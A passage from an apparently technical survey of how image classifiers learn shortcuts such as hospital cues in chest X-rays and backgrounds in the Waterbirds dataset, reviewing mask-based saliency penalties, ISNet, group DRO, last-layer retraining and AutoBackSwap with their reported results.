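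Developers have also begun to train the saliency maps of larger systems. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, for the alignment of its saliency maps. The trained model was more accurate than the original on images with added noise. The researchers also tested their method for computing the maps by deleting and inserting parts of images, and it matched or outperformed leading alternatives. That test evaluates the mapping method but doesn't show whether the reward changed which parts of an image the model relies on. Finding out would require testing the model on the same edited images before and after training.

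## Chest X-rays: training with masks to ignore hospital cues

Chest X-rays differ between hospitals in ways that have nothing to do with disease. A network can use these differences as a shortcut when most of the sick patients in its training data come from one hospital. Developers can try to prevent this with a mask, which marks the part of the image that an expert would use. During training they penalise the network for depending on anything outside the mask. The trained network works without a mask.

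In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested whether training with masks improves both a classifier's accuracy under a distribution shift and its saliency maps. On real X-rays, one often improved without the other. Results on an artificial task supported the common assumption that a network which generalises well has maps that highlight the right anatomy.

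### Tying disease to the hospital or the camera view

In the first X-ray task, the network had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in images from PadChest and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Viviano and colleagues chose the 5,542 training images so that 90% of the patients with cardiomegaly came from PadChest and 10% from NIH. They reversed these shares in the validation and test sets. Every set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and equal numbers from each collection.

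The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the cue was the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam can pass through a patient from back to front or from front to back, and the two views look different. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, while at test 90% had the other. The researchers also built a version of each task with no link between disease and cue.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score healthy patients higher than sick ones, which happens if it relies on a shortcut whose link to the disease has reversed.

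For example, suppose a classifier detects only the hospital and gives PadChest images the higher score. On data like the training set, it ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient comes from PadChest and the healthy one from NIH, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both patients come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.90. On the test set, its AUC is 0.10.

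To measure localisation, the researchers selected the hottest pixels in each map, as many as the mask contained, and computed the intersection over union of those pixels and the mask. A random map would score about 0.33 against a mask that covers half the image, but only about 0.05 against one that covers a tenth, so the scores are comparable only within a task. For cardiomegaly, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because maps in an earlier study had often highlighted the patient's shoulder. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of the disease.

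### Three penalties and a control

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), GradMask and ActDiff each add a penalty to the usual classification loss *L_clf*:

$$L_{\text{RRR}} = L_{clf} + \lambda \sum_j \Big[(1-m_j)\,\frac{\partial(\log p_0+\log p_1)}{\partial x_j}\Big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L_{clf} + \lambda\, \Big\lVert (1-m)\cdot\frac{\partial |y_0-y_1|}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2$$

$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L_{clf} + \lambda\, \big\lVert o(x_{masked}) - o(x)\big\rVert_2$$

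Here *x* is the image and *m* is the mask, which is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside. The network's raw scores for "healthy" and "sick" are *y*₀ and *y*₁, the corresponding probabilities are *p*₀ and *p*₁, and λ is the penalty's weight.

RRR and GradMask are attribution losses that penalise the size of the input gradient outside the mask, so that small changes to the background should barely affect the output. With two classes, the gradient in the RRR penalty equals the gradient of the score difference *y*₁ − *y*₀ multiplied by *p*₀ − *p*₁. This factor is zero when the network assigns both classes equal probability, so the penalty vanishes however strongly the background affects the scores. GradMask penalises the gradient of the score difference itself, so it still works on these images. Using the difference also prevents the network from avoiding the penalty by moving its evidence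 from one class score to the other, as it did in the example of the fish and the dog.

Like any input gradient, the ones in these penalties can be zero even though removing a whole hospital tag would change the prediction.

Viviano and colleagues introduced ActDiff, which uses masks but no saliency maps. It copies each image and randomly shuffles the pixels outside the mask to make *x_masked*. It then penalises the distance between the two versions' features *o*, which the network computes just before the final classification. If shuffling the background leaves these features unchanged, the prediction cannot depend on how the background is arranged. But shuffling preserves the background's average brightness, so ActDiff does not penalise a network for identifying a hospital by its darker images.

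The researchers also tried an adversarial variant. They trained a second network to predict from the features whether the image had a scrambled background, and trained the classifier to make those predictions less accurate.

The control was masked training, which has no penalty. The network trains only on images with scrambled backgrounds and then classifies whole images.

Viviano and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and trained each version ten times from different random starts. They chose λ and the learning rate using the AUC on the validation set, where the link between disease and cue was already reversed.

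### Counting crosses

In the artificial task, the network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. The crosses could appear anywhere. Each picture also had a small marker in a bottom corner, on the right if there were two crosses and on the left if there was one. The researchers swapped the corners in the validation and test pictures.

Ordinary training produced a network that relied completely on the marker, with a validation AUC of 0. ActDiff, the adversarial variant and masked training all solved the task. GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best scores, but they kept the network from relying on the marker. With all four penalties, saliency moved away from the marker, and runs with higher overlap also had higher AUC.

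Masked training was an exception, because it generalised well but its saliency maps still highlighted the marker. Viviano and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can build pattern detectors from what lies inside the mask, and these may also respond to similar patterns outside it. For instance, a detector for the edges of a cross might respond to the edges of the marker, even though the marker never helped the network in training.

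### Results on real X-rays

The table gives average test results. Overlap is for integrated gradients.

| | Hospital link: AUC | Hospital link: overlap | View link: AUC | View link: overlap | No hospital link: AUC | No view link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
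| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

With the hospital link, ActDiff greatly improved the maps, raising overlap from 0.33 to 0.58, but it raised AUC by only 0.03, no more than the typical variation between runs. Masked training had the highest AUC but also varied the most. Its overlap was only slightly better than that of ordinary training, and on average its maps put even more heat on the shoulder.

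The view link had a stronger effect on ordinary training, which reached an AUC of 0.20, not far above the 0.10 that a pure view detector would get. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, while overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Overlap also fell for input gradients and occlusion maps, so the drop is not specific to integrated gradients. The occlusion maps record how much the output changed when the researchers blanked each cell of a 15-by-15 grid in turn. GradMask had better maps than ActDiff by all three methods, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

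The researchers also averaged the maps over many images. In these averages, ActDiff seemed to move the heat towards the lungs, even though overlap measured image by image had fallen. A developer who looked only at the averages would have thought the maps had improved.

The maps were somewhat related to the shortcut. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link from the training data and used ordinary training, overlap rose from 0.33 to 0.42 in the hospital task and from 0.05 to 0.10 in the view task, and AUC also rose. But overlap failed as a way to choose between debiasing methods, which is probably how a developer would use it.

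### How much of this is tuning?

The RRR results provide little evidence about the method. In both tasks with a shortcut, the search selected the smallest available λ, 0.0001, so the penalty had very little effect.

ActDiff's fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 in the task with no hospital link also depends on tuning. The ten runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The researchers suspected that the penalty was too strong and repeated the search, allowing far smaller values of λ. The new search gave a λ of 10⁻¹⁶, which in effect switches the penalty off, and the AUC returned to 0.93. The new learning rate was also about 19 times lower, so the penalty may not have caused the whole drop.

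The same wider search raises doubts about ActDiff's largest success. With the view link, it chose a λ of about 10⁻¹² and reached an AUC of 0.71, slightly above the original 0.68. A penalty with that weight should have almost no effect on training, so something else probably caused much of the improvement over 0.20, although Viviano and colleagues suggest that the small pneumonia boxes make even a tiny λ powerful. The cause may be the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training. However, the search for ordinary training covered the same range of learning rates and chose a high one, which counts against this explanation. Running ordinary training at ActDiff's learning rate would help test it.

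All these methods also benefited from validation data with the link reversed, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut may not have. When the researchers gave the validation set the same 90% link as the training set and fixed λ at 1, ActDiff scored 0.33 in the view task, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. In the hospital task, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.96 in validation but 0.64 at test. Masked training had the best test scores in both tasks, with 0.78 in the hospital task and 0.43 in the view task. The researchers recommend validating on data from a different environment, which they note a developer can do without knowing what the shortcut is.

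### Why the maps and the accuracy came apart

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the root cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". Two hospitals' images may differ in contrast or sharpness, which affect the heart as much as the shoulder. A mask cannot separate such a cue from the disease, so a network could still use the shortcut even when all its saliency falls inside the mask.

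A shortcut can also be an object inside the mask. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who studied a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the image usually means the patient has already been diagnosed. The classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A drain passes into the chest, so a saliency map that highlights the area around it could count as good localisation.

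Some evidence outside a tight lung mask is legitimate. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that tight masks lowered F1, a score that is high only when a classifier finds most cases of a condition and raises few false alarms. Masks with a wider margin recovered part of the loss. Penalizing all heat outside the lungs may therefore remove useful information along with the shortcut.

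Viviano and colleagues are careful not to generalise their result too far, because they used small datasets, very large shifts and only medical images, and tested only methods that rely on masks. They also did not directly measure how much the network relies on hospital cues. A low AUC when the link between hospital and disease is reversed may mean that the network uses those cues, or that it never learned to recognise the disease. Changing only the hospital's traces in a patient's image would distinguish these explanations, but that is hard when nobody knows exactly what the traces are.

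### ISNet and the penalty on background relevance

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, report a much more favourable result for training with masks. Their network, ISNet, penalises the background in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

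1. Compute a relevance map for every class, and ignore the signs of the values.
2. Divide each map by its average relevance inside the mask.
3. Combine the values outside the mask into one number, *r*, giving extra weight to the hottest spots.
4. Add a penalty that, with the usual settings, equals ln(1 + *r*). It is zero when the background has no relevance.

Bassi and colleagues use the maps for all classes because a penalty on only one class would let the network avoid it as in the fish-and-dog example. Step 2 stops the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking the whole map. The network could still reduce it by increasing the object's relevance without changing the background's, but a second penalty limits this by keeping the total relevance inside the mask within a fixed range.

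To test whether the networks relied on the background, the researchers added a circle, square or triangle to the background of each training image, depending on its class. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, with no shapes and with the shapes swapped between classes. A classifier that ignores the shapes should score the same in all three tests. The first three columns below give F1 for telling three breeds of dog apart. The last two give F1 on X-rays from outside sources, for networks trained without added shapes.

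| | Dogs: same shapes | Dogs: no shapes | Dogs: swapped shapes | COVID-19, outside hospitals | Tuberculosis, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.466 | 0.599 |
| Background erased first | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.645 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.773 | 0.738 |

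ISNet's scores barely changed when the shapes changed, which is direct evidence that it did not rely on them. The only other method with this result was a pipeline in which one network finds the object and erases everything else before a second network classifies it. Penalizing Grad-CAM maps did little to stop the classifier from relying on the shapes. Bassi and colleagues explain that such training can produce maps with no heat on the background even though the background still affects the output.

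The X-ray tasks had a natural link between disease and hospital. In the tuberculosis task, for example, every training image of a sick patient came from one collection and every healthy one from another. On test images from these collections, ISNet had an F1 of 0.974, slightly below ordinary training, which exceeded 0.985. On outside images, ISNet did far better than ordinary training, as one would expect if it did not rely on the shortcut.

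The results are compatible with those of Viviano and colleagues because the two studies test different claims. Bassi and colleagues show that a penalty on the right kind of map can reduce reliance on a background cue, much as the penalties did in the crosses task. Viviano and colleagues show that a better map does not guarantee a better classifier, and the failure of the Grad-CAM penalty supports this. Bassi and colleagues do not report whether overlap predicted accuracy across runs, and they judged the maps for X-rays without added shapes mainly by looking at examples.

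The tuberculosis results also suggest that some of ISNet's advantage came from something other than ignoring the background. Erasing the background completely raised F1 only from 0.566 to 0.576, while ISNet reached 0.738. Bassi and colleagues suggest that a classifier given only cut-out lungs may start to use the lungs' outline, which would limit the erasing pipeline's performance.

Two results do appear to conflict. When Bassi and colleagues tested their COVID-19 classifier, trained on images with the background erased, on whole images, its F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues got their best AUC in the hospital task from the same kind of switch. The way each group hid the background may explain the difference. Viviano and colleagues shuffled the pixels, which kept their range of brightness and created no fixed border, whereas a whole image contains entirely new input for a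 network trained only on erased backgrounds. The tasks and measures also differed.

ISNet needs a map for every class, so training slows as the number of classes grows. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, redesigned it so that training time no longer depends on that number.

### Predicting disease with the lungs hidden

Another way to look for a shortcut is to hide the relevant region and see whether the classifier still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 PadChest images in *Mask of Truth*. They trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on five versions of the images: whole, with the lungs hidden, with a box around the lungs hidden, with only the lungs visible, and with only the box visible. The boxes matter because a lung-shaped hole still shows the lungs' outline.

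Networks trained and tested on images with the whole box hidden still predicted disease well. The lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. As a baseline, the researchers predicted each condition from only the patient's birth year, sex and camera view, and got AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. The networks did better than this, so they used information in the image margins beyond these three facts.

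A network trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden has to use whatever remains, so its success shows that cues exist outside the lungs but not that an ordinary network uses them. Networks trained on whole images are more informative, and they did better on all five conditions when Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, performance on some conditions fell to about 0.5. This suggests that the networks rely heavily on the surroundings, though an image showing only the lungs also looks less like a normal X-ray. The networks' internal features for whole images were also closer to those for images without lungs (a similarity of 0.90) than to those for lungs alone (0.76).

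Some medical evidence remains when the lungs are hidden. The heart, which doctors need to see to diagnose cardiomegaly, is still partly visible, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask. To check how much a person could still see, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to label 75 images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in the images with the lungs hidden, including one of cardiomegaly in which the heart was still in view.

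On whole images from the NIH collection, networks trained on whole images had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72. Networks trained on images without the lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if their cues were specific to PadChest, but those trained on lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Neither of the latter two groups had trained on whole images, so this test can't separate the effect of losing a shortcut from the effect of unfamiliar input.

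Sourget and colleagues also studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Hiding the disc brought the AUC close to 0.5, which suggested that the classifier relied on the disc. They then tested a network trained on the disc alone, slightly enlarging the visible area only in images of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently using the size of the visible disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma, but a saliency map that highlighted the disc would still have looked correct.

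### Newer penalties on lung maps

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier so that its heat maps resemble lung masks. The heat maps are made with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. A small second network learns to distinguish real lung masks from the classifier's maps, and the classifier is penalised whenever the second network correctly identifies one of its maps. The aim is to reduce "framing sensitivity", the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change but the evidence stays the same.

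The researchers used a public collection of X-rays in four classes: COVID-19, other lung infections, viral pneumonia and normal. Training DenseNet-121 with masks raised F1 from 0.898 to 0.926 and reduced the share of saliency-map heat outside the lungs from 32.5% to 27.0%. The share of predictions that changed under small rotations fell from 11.8% to 9.8%. Two other standard networks improved by similar amounts.

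These figures don't show that the classifier relies less on the surroundings. Batchuluun and colleagues define framing sensitivity by how the prediction changes, but calculate it as the share of heat outside the lungs, which their penalty directly reduces. They also train only the map for the correct class, so the classifier could still use the surroundings through its scores for the other classes. ISNet's developers prevented this by training the maps for every class.

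The gain in F1 is also hard to interpret. To balance the classes, the researchers added altered copies of images before splitting the data into training and test sets. Viral pneumonia was expanded from 1,345 images to 5,000, so almost three quarters of that class were copies, and versions of the same X-ray could appear in both sets. The collection also combines images from several hospitals, and the model wasn't tested on data from elsewhere, so any hospital cue that helped in training would have helped in testing too.

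*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, addresses cues inside the lungs. During training, the method blurs the lungs to weaken texture, shuffles tiles to disturb shape, and halves the brightness. It penalises the network if one of these changes lowers the score much more than the others. This at least deals with properties that a saliency map cannot show, although it isn't obvious that a good diagnosis should depend equally on all three. DenseNet-121's F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.931 on the same collection.

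The follow-up also has a simpler map penalty, which applies only when more heat falls outside the lungs than inside. The ordinary network already had 90.4% of its heat inside, so this penalty would rarely have applied, and the gain probably had another cause. The earlier paper reports 67.5% rather than 90.4% for the same measure and type of network, even though its table of right and wrong predictions is identical. Neither paper explains the difference.

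### Can a map warn of errors at a new hospital?

A saliency map might still help a doctor spot individual mistakes, even if a good map doesn't show that the classifier is free of shortcuts. Viviano and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the average maps for right and wrong predictions on real X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two types of network, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on NIH images, then examined 303,768 decisions per network on images from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi.

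They scored each map by its "enrichment", the share of heat on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. Heat spread evenly over the image scores 1. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive predictions were wrong, but DenseNet-121's maps had a median enrichment of about 1.6 whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The researchers then measured how well enrichment separated correct reports from false alarms, again using AUC. For DenseNet-121, the AUC was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, compared with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685 for the network's own confidence. They also calibrated an error detector at NIH that used confidence. Adding enrichment to it never improved the AUC by more than about 0.01 for either network.

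In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. At NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi such reports were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of diseases, since enrichment was almost useless at both sites within single diseases. A hospital that installs such a detector won't know its own mix of diseases and errors in advance.

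A model that ranks patients well at a new hospital may still make poor decisions there. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above others fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the cut-off chosen at NIH, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals reset cut-offs on local cases and use confidence to monitor errors. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's reports reduced false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest reduced them only to 50.3%.

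## Waterbirds: breaking the link between bird and background

With chest X-rays, nobody knew exactly which traces of the hospital a network was using. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers chose the shortcut, so they could break it on purpose and measure the effect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 species, and pasted them onto scenes of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds.

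In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The table shows how a rule that uses only the background would perform.

| Group | Training images | Rule's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Landbird | All right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Waterbird | All wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Landbird | All wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Waterbird | All right |

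The rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95.0%) correctly without using the bird itself. It misclassifies all 240 images in the two small groups, so its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, is zero.

The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the small groups would otherwise contain too few images to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when they average accuracy, so a classifier that uses only the background would score 95%. It would score 50% on a plain average over the test images. Later papers differ in which average they report, so their averages are not comparable.

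When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in the ordinary way, it reached a weighted average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised many of these exceptions, since what it learned from them did not generalise to new images.

### Is the background to blame?

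A network could also do badly on waterbirds in a forest because it has seen few waterbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) separated the two explanations by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then testing them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey |
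|---|---|---|
| No link between bird and background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% link | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% link | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

For the network trained with the 95% link, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. The network could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without the link, but the background often influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

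The last row complicates the use of worst-group accuracy as a measure of reliance. That network was never trained on a label together with a background, so it could not have learned the link from these images. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was about as low as that of the network trained with the 95% link. Unfamiliar clutter may have lowered its accuracy. Its earlier training on ImageNet may also have tied its features for waterbirds to water.

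Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task so that networks had to classify the background, which made the bird the shortcut. With a 95% link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds in place and 93.1% without them. Backgrounds are therefore not always the easier cue, at least for a network with this pretraining.

### Group DRO and last-layer refitting

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

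$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *ℓ* is the loss on an image *x* with label *y*, and *P_g* is the set of images in group *g*. In practice, the algorithm assigns each group an importance and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. The developer has to know both the background and the label of every training image.

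Group DRO works well only if the network can't fit the training set perfectly. Once every group's loss is close to zero, there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalised large weights or stopped training early. In their tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy, weighted to match the training set's mix of backgrounds, fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

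Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer, a much smaller change, was enough. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then fitted a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. Only this small held-out set needs background labels. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered the weighted average from 98.1% to 94.2%.

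### AutoBackSwap: training on new combinations

Both of these methods need some images that break the link. If a training set has no waterbirds on land, group DRO has no such group to favour, and a developer can't assemble a balanced set for the last layer. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, published in June 2026, make the missing combinations instead. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

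1. Mark the bird in a few hundred training images, using a 16-by-16 grid. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. Train a small network, the detector, on these grids and use it to find the bird in every training image.
3. Cut out each bird and fill the hole with an inpainting network, which generates plausible scenery.
4. Train the classifier on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after rotating, shifting and resizing them. The label always follows the bird.

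AutoBackSwap applies two thresholds to the score that the detector gives each grid square. It cuts out the bird using only squares that very probably contain it, so that little of the old background is included. For the background, it removes every square that might contain the bird, because a leftover wing could lead the inpainting network to draw a bird again.

AutoBackSwap doesn't need background labels. It picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. Since 95% of the waterbirds' backgrounds show water and 5% of the landbirds' do, both kinds of bird appear on water about half the time. Drawing at random from all the backgrounds would put birds on water only 26% of the time, but the rate would still be the same for both kinds. Worst-group accuracy with this simpler scheme was within half a point of AutoBackSwap's. The backgrounds evidently don't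 have to be balanced, as long as they are unrelated to the label.

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with other methods on the full training set and on a version without the two small groups. The averages here are plain averages over the test images.

| | Full set: worst group | Full set: average | No small groups: worst group | No small groups: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
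| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last-layer refitting | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

On the full set, AutoBackSwap's lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because its 93.0% is practically the same as the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for refitting. Group DRO also did much worse here than in Sagawa and colleagues' own tests. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by overall validation accuracy, to avoid using background labels, while Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy.

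AutoBackSwap's advantage is clearest when the small groups are missing. Refitting the last layer then did worse than ordinary training, presumably because the "balanced" images contained only birds on matching backgrounds, so the layer learned the shortcut again. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method, which also edits foregrounds and backgrounds, held up fairly well, but it needs an outline of the bird in every training image. Generic augmentation, which included pasting pieces of one image into another, lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%.

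Even this harder test used some information about mismatched birds, because Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on the version that included the small groups, partly by worst-group accuracy, and kept the same settings after removing those groups.

The plain average rose with AutoBackSwap, but accuracy on images like those in the training set could still have fallen. Half of the test images have mismatched backgrounds, and gains on those could outweigh such a loss.

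The labels can be rough as long as they cover the whole bird. Marking every square that touched the bird barely lowered worst-group accuracy, but marking only squares entirely inside the bird lowered it a great deal, probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the background. The quality of the inpainting mattered less. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background lowered accuracy by only about two points.

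Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. It has six versions that differ in the type and level of shift. AutoBackSwap beat ordinary training on worst-group accuracy in five of them, raising it from 34.5% to 72.5% in one. Chang and colleagues' method beat AutoBackSwap in two versions. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, beat it in three without any training on the dataset. But CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%, which may be because the class names contain the words "water" and "land" and drew it to the background.

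The third dataset, Spurious Vehicles, contains generated pictures of four vehicle types in four settings, and the test set swaps the settings between types. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, and AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% when it used full outlines of the vehicles instead of the detector's predictions.

All three datasets use pasted or generated images, so these results provide little evidence about ordinary photographs. Waterbirds especially favours AutoBackSwap, because the method makes its training images in much the same way as Sagawa and colleagues made the test images. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) also points out that Waterbirds tests only one shortcut. Swapping backgrounds would not remove a cue on the object itself.

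### What each method changes inside the network

Refitting the last layer does not change the feature maps. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and passes the averages directly to the last layer, so a Grad-CAM map can change only if the weights on those feature maps change, as in the 2×2 grid. Refitting could reduce the weights on water and forest features or increase the weights on beak and feather features. Either change should increase the bird's share of the heat and could raise worst-group accuracy, because the bird would outweigh the background more often.

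Kirichenko and colleagues found a way to measure the background's contribution without a saliency map. On Waterbirds, their network's class score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background alone. Comparing the background-only score before and after refitting would therefore show which of the two changes had happened.

Refitting can only use features the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images whose shape and texture conflict, like the cat with elephant skin. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the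 network's features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to identify it reliably.

Background swapping trains the whole network, so it can change the features. A feature that responds to water no longer helps classify the bird, so training may weaken it or turn it into something more useful. But the loss doesn't require this. A network that still detects water but gives it no weight would classify just as well, and its Grad-CAM map could look the same as one from a network that had stopped detecting water. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher could freeze the features and train a small classifier to predict land or water from them.

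Group DRO also trains every layer, but its gains may come mostly from the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

These are predictions about the maps, not results. Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy but no saliency maps, and so do Roder and Schweighofer. Kirichenko and colleagues base their account on edited images and mention saliency maps as a possible way to guide the last layer in future work.

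### An explanation built from segments

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a classifier whose explanation is part of its computation. Pretrained models first cut the image into segments that match named concepts. The classifier scores each segment for the concepts, turns those into a score for each class, and adds up the results:

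$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

Here *g* is segment *i*'s score for class *y*, and *α* is the segment's learned weight. Each term is the segment's exact contribution to the class score, apart from a constant that the explanation omits. In most networks, Grad-CAM only approximates such contributions. But the displayed map normally keeps only positive contributions to the predicted class, so it can leave out evidence against the other class, as in the example of the fish and the dog.

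On Waterbirds, the model had a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, better than the 65.1% of the best similar model in the comparison but far below refitting's 92.9%. Eisenberg and colleagues list its average accuracy as 85.7%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training, but most of this gap seems to come from calculating the two averages differently. For a close variant of the model, they report accuracies of about 96% and 98% on the two large groups and 72% and 73% on the small ones. Weighting these by the groups' shares of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do, gives an average of about 96%.

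Dividing the image into segments accounts for little of the gain in worst-group accuracy. In a separate set of runs, the full model reached 71.3%, and a version that treated the whole image as one segment reached 68.7%.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could classify birds from the background. They took 1,000 test images and kept only the pixels outside all of the model's segments, which it normally does not receive. From these pixels, the model correctly classified 91% and 97% of the birds in the two large groups, but only 30% and 35% in the small ones. It had evidently learned to treat the background as a sign of the class. It may have learned this during the short warm-up on whole images, before it began training on segments.

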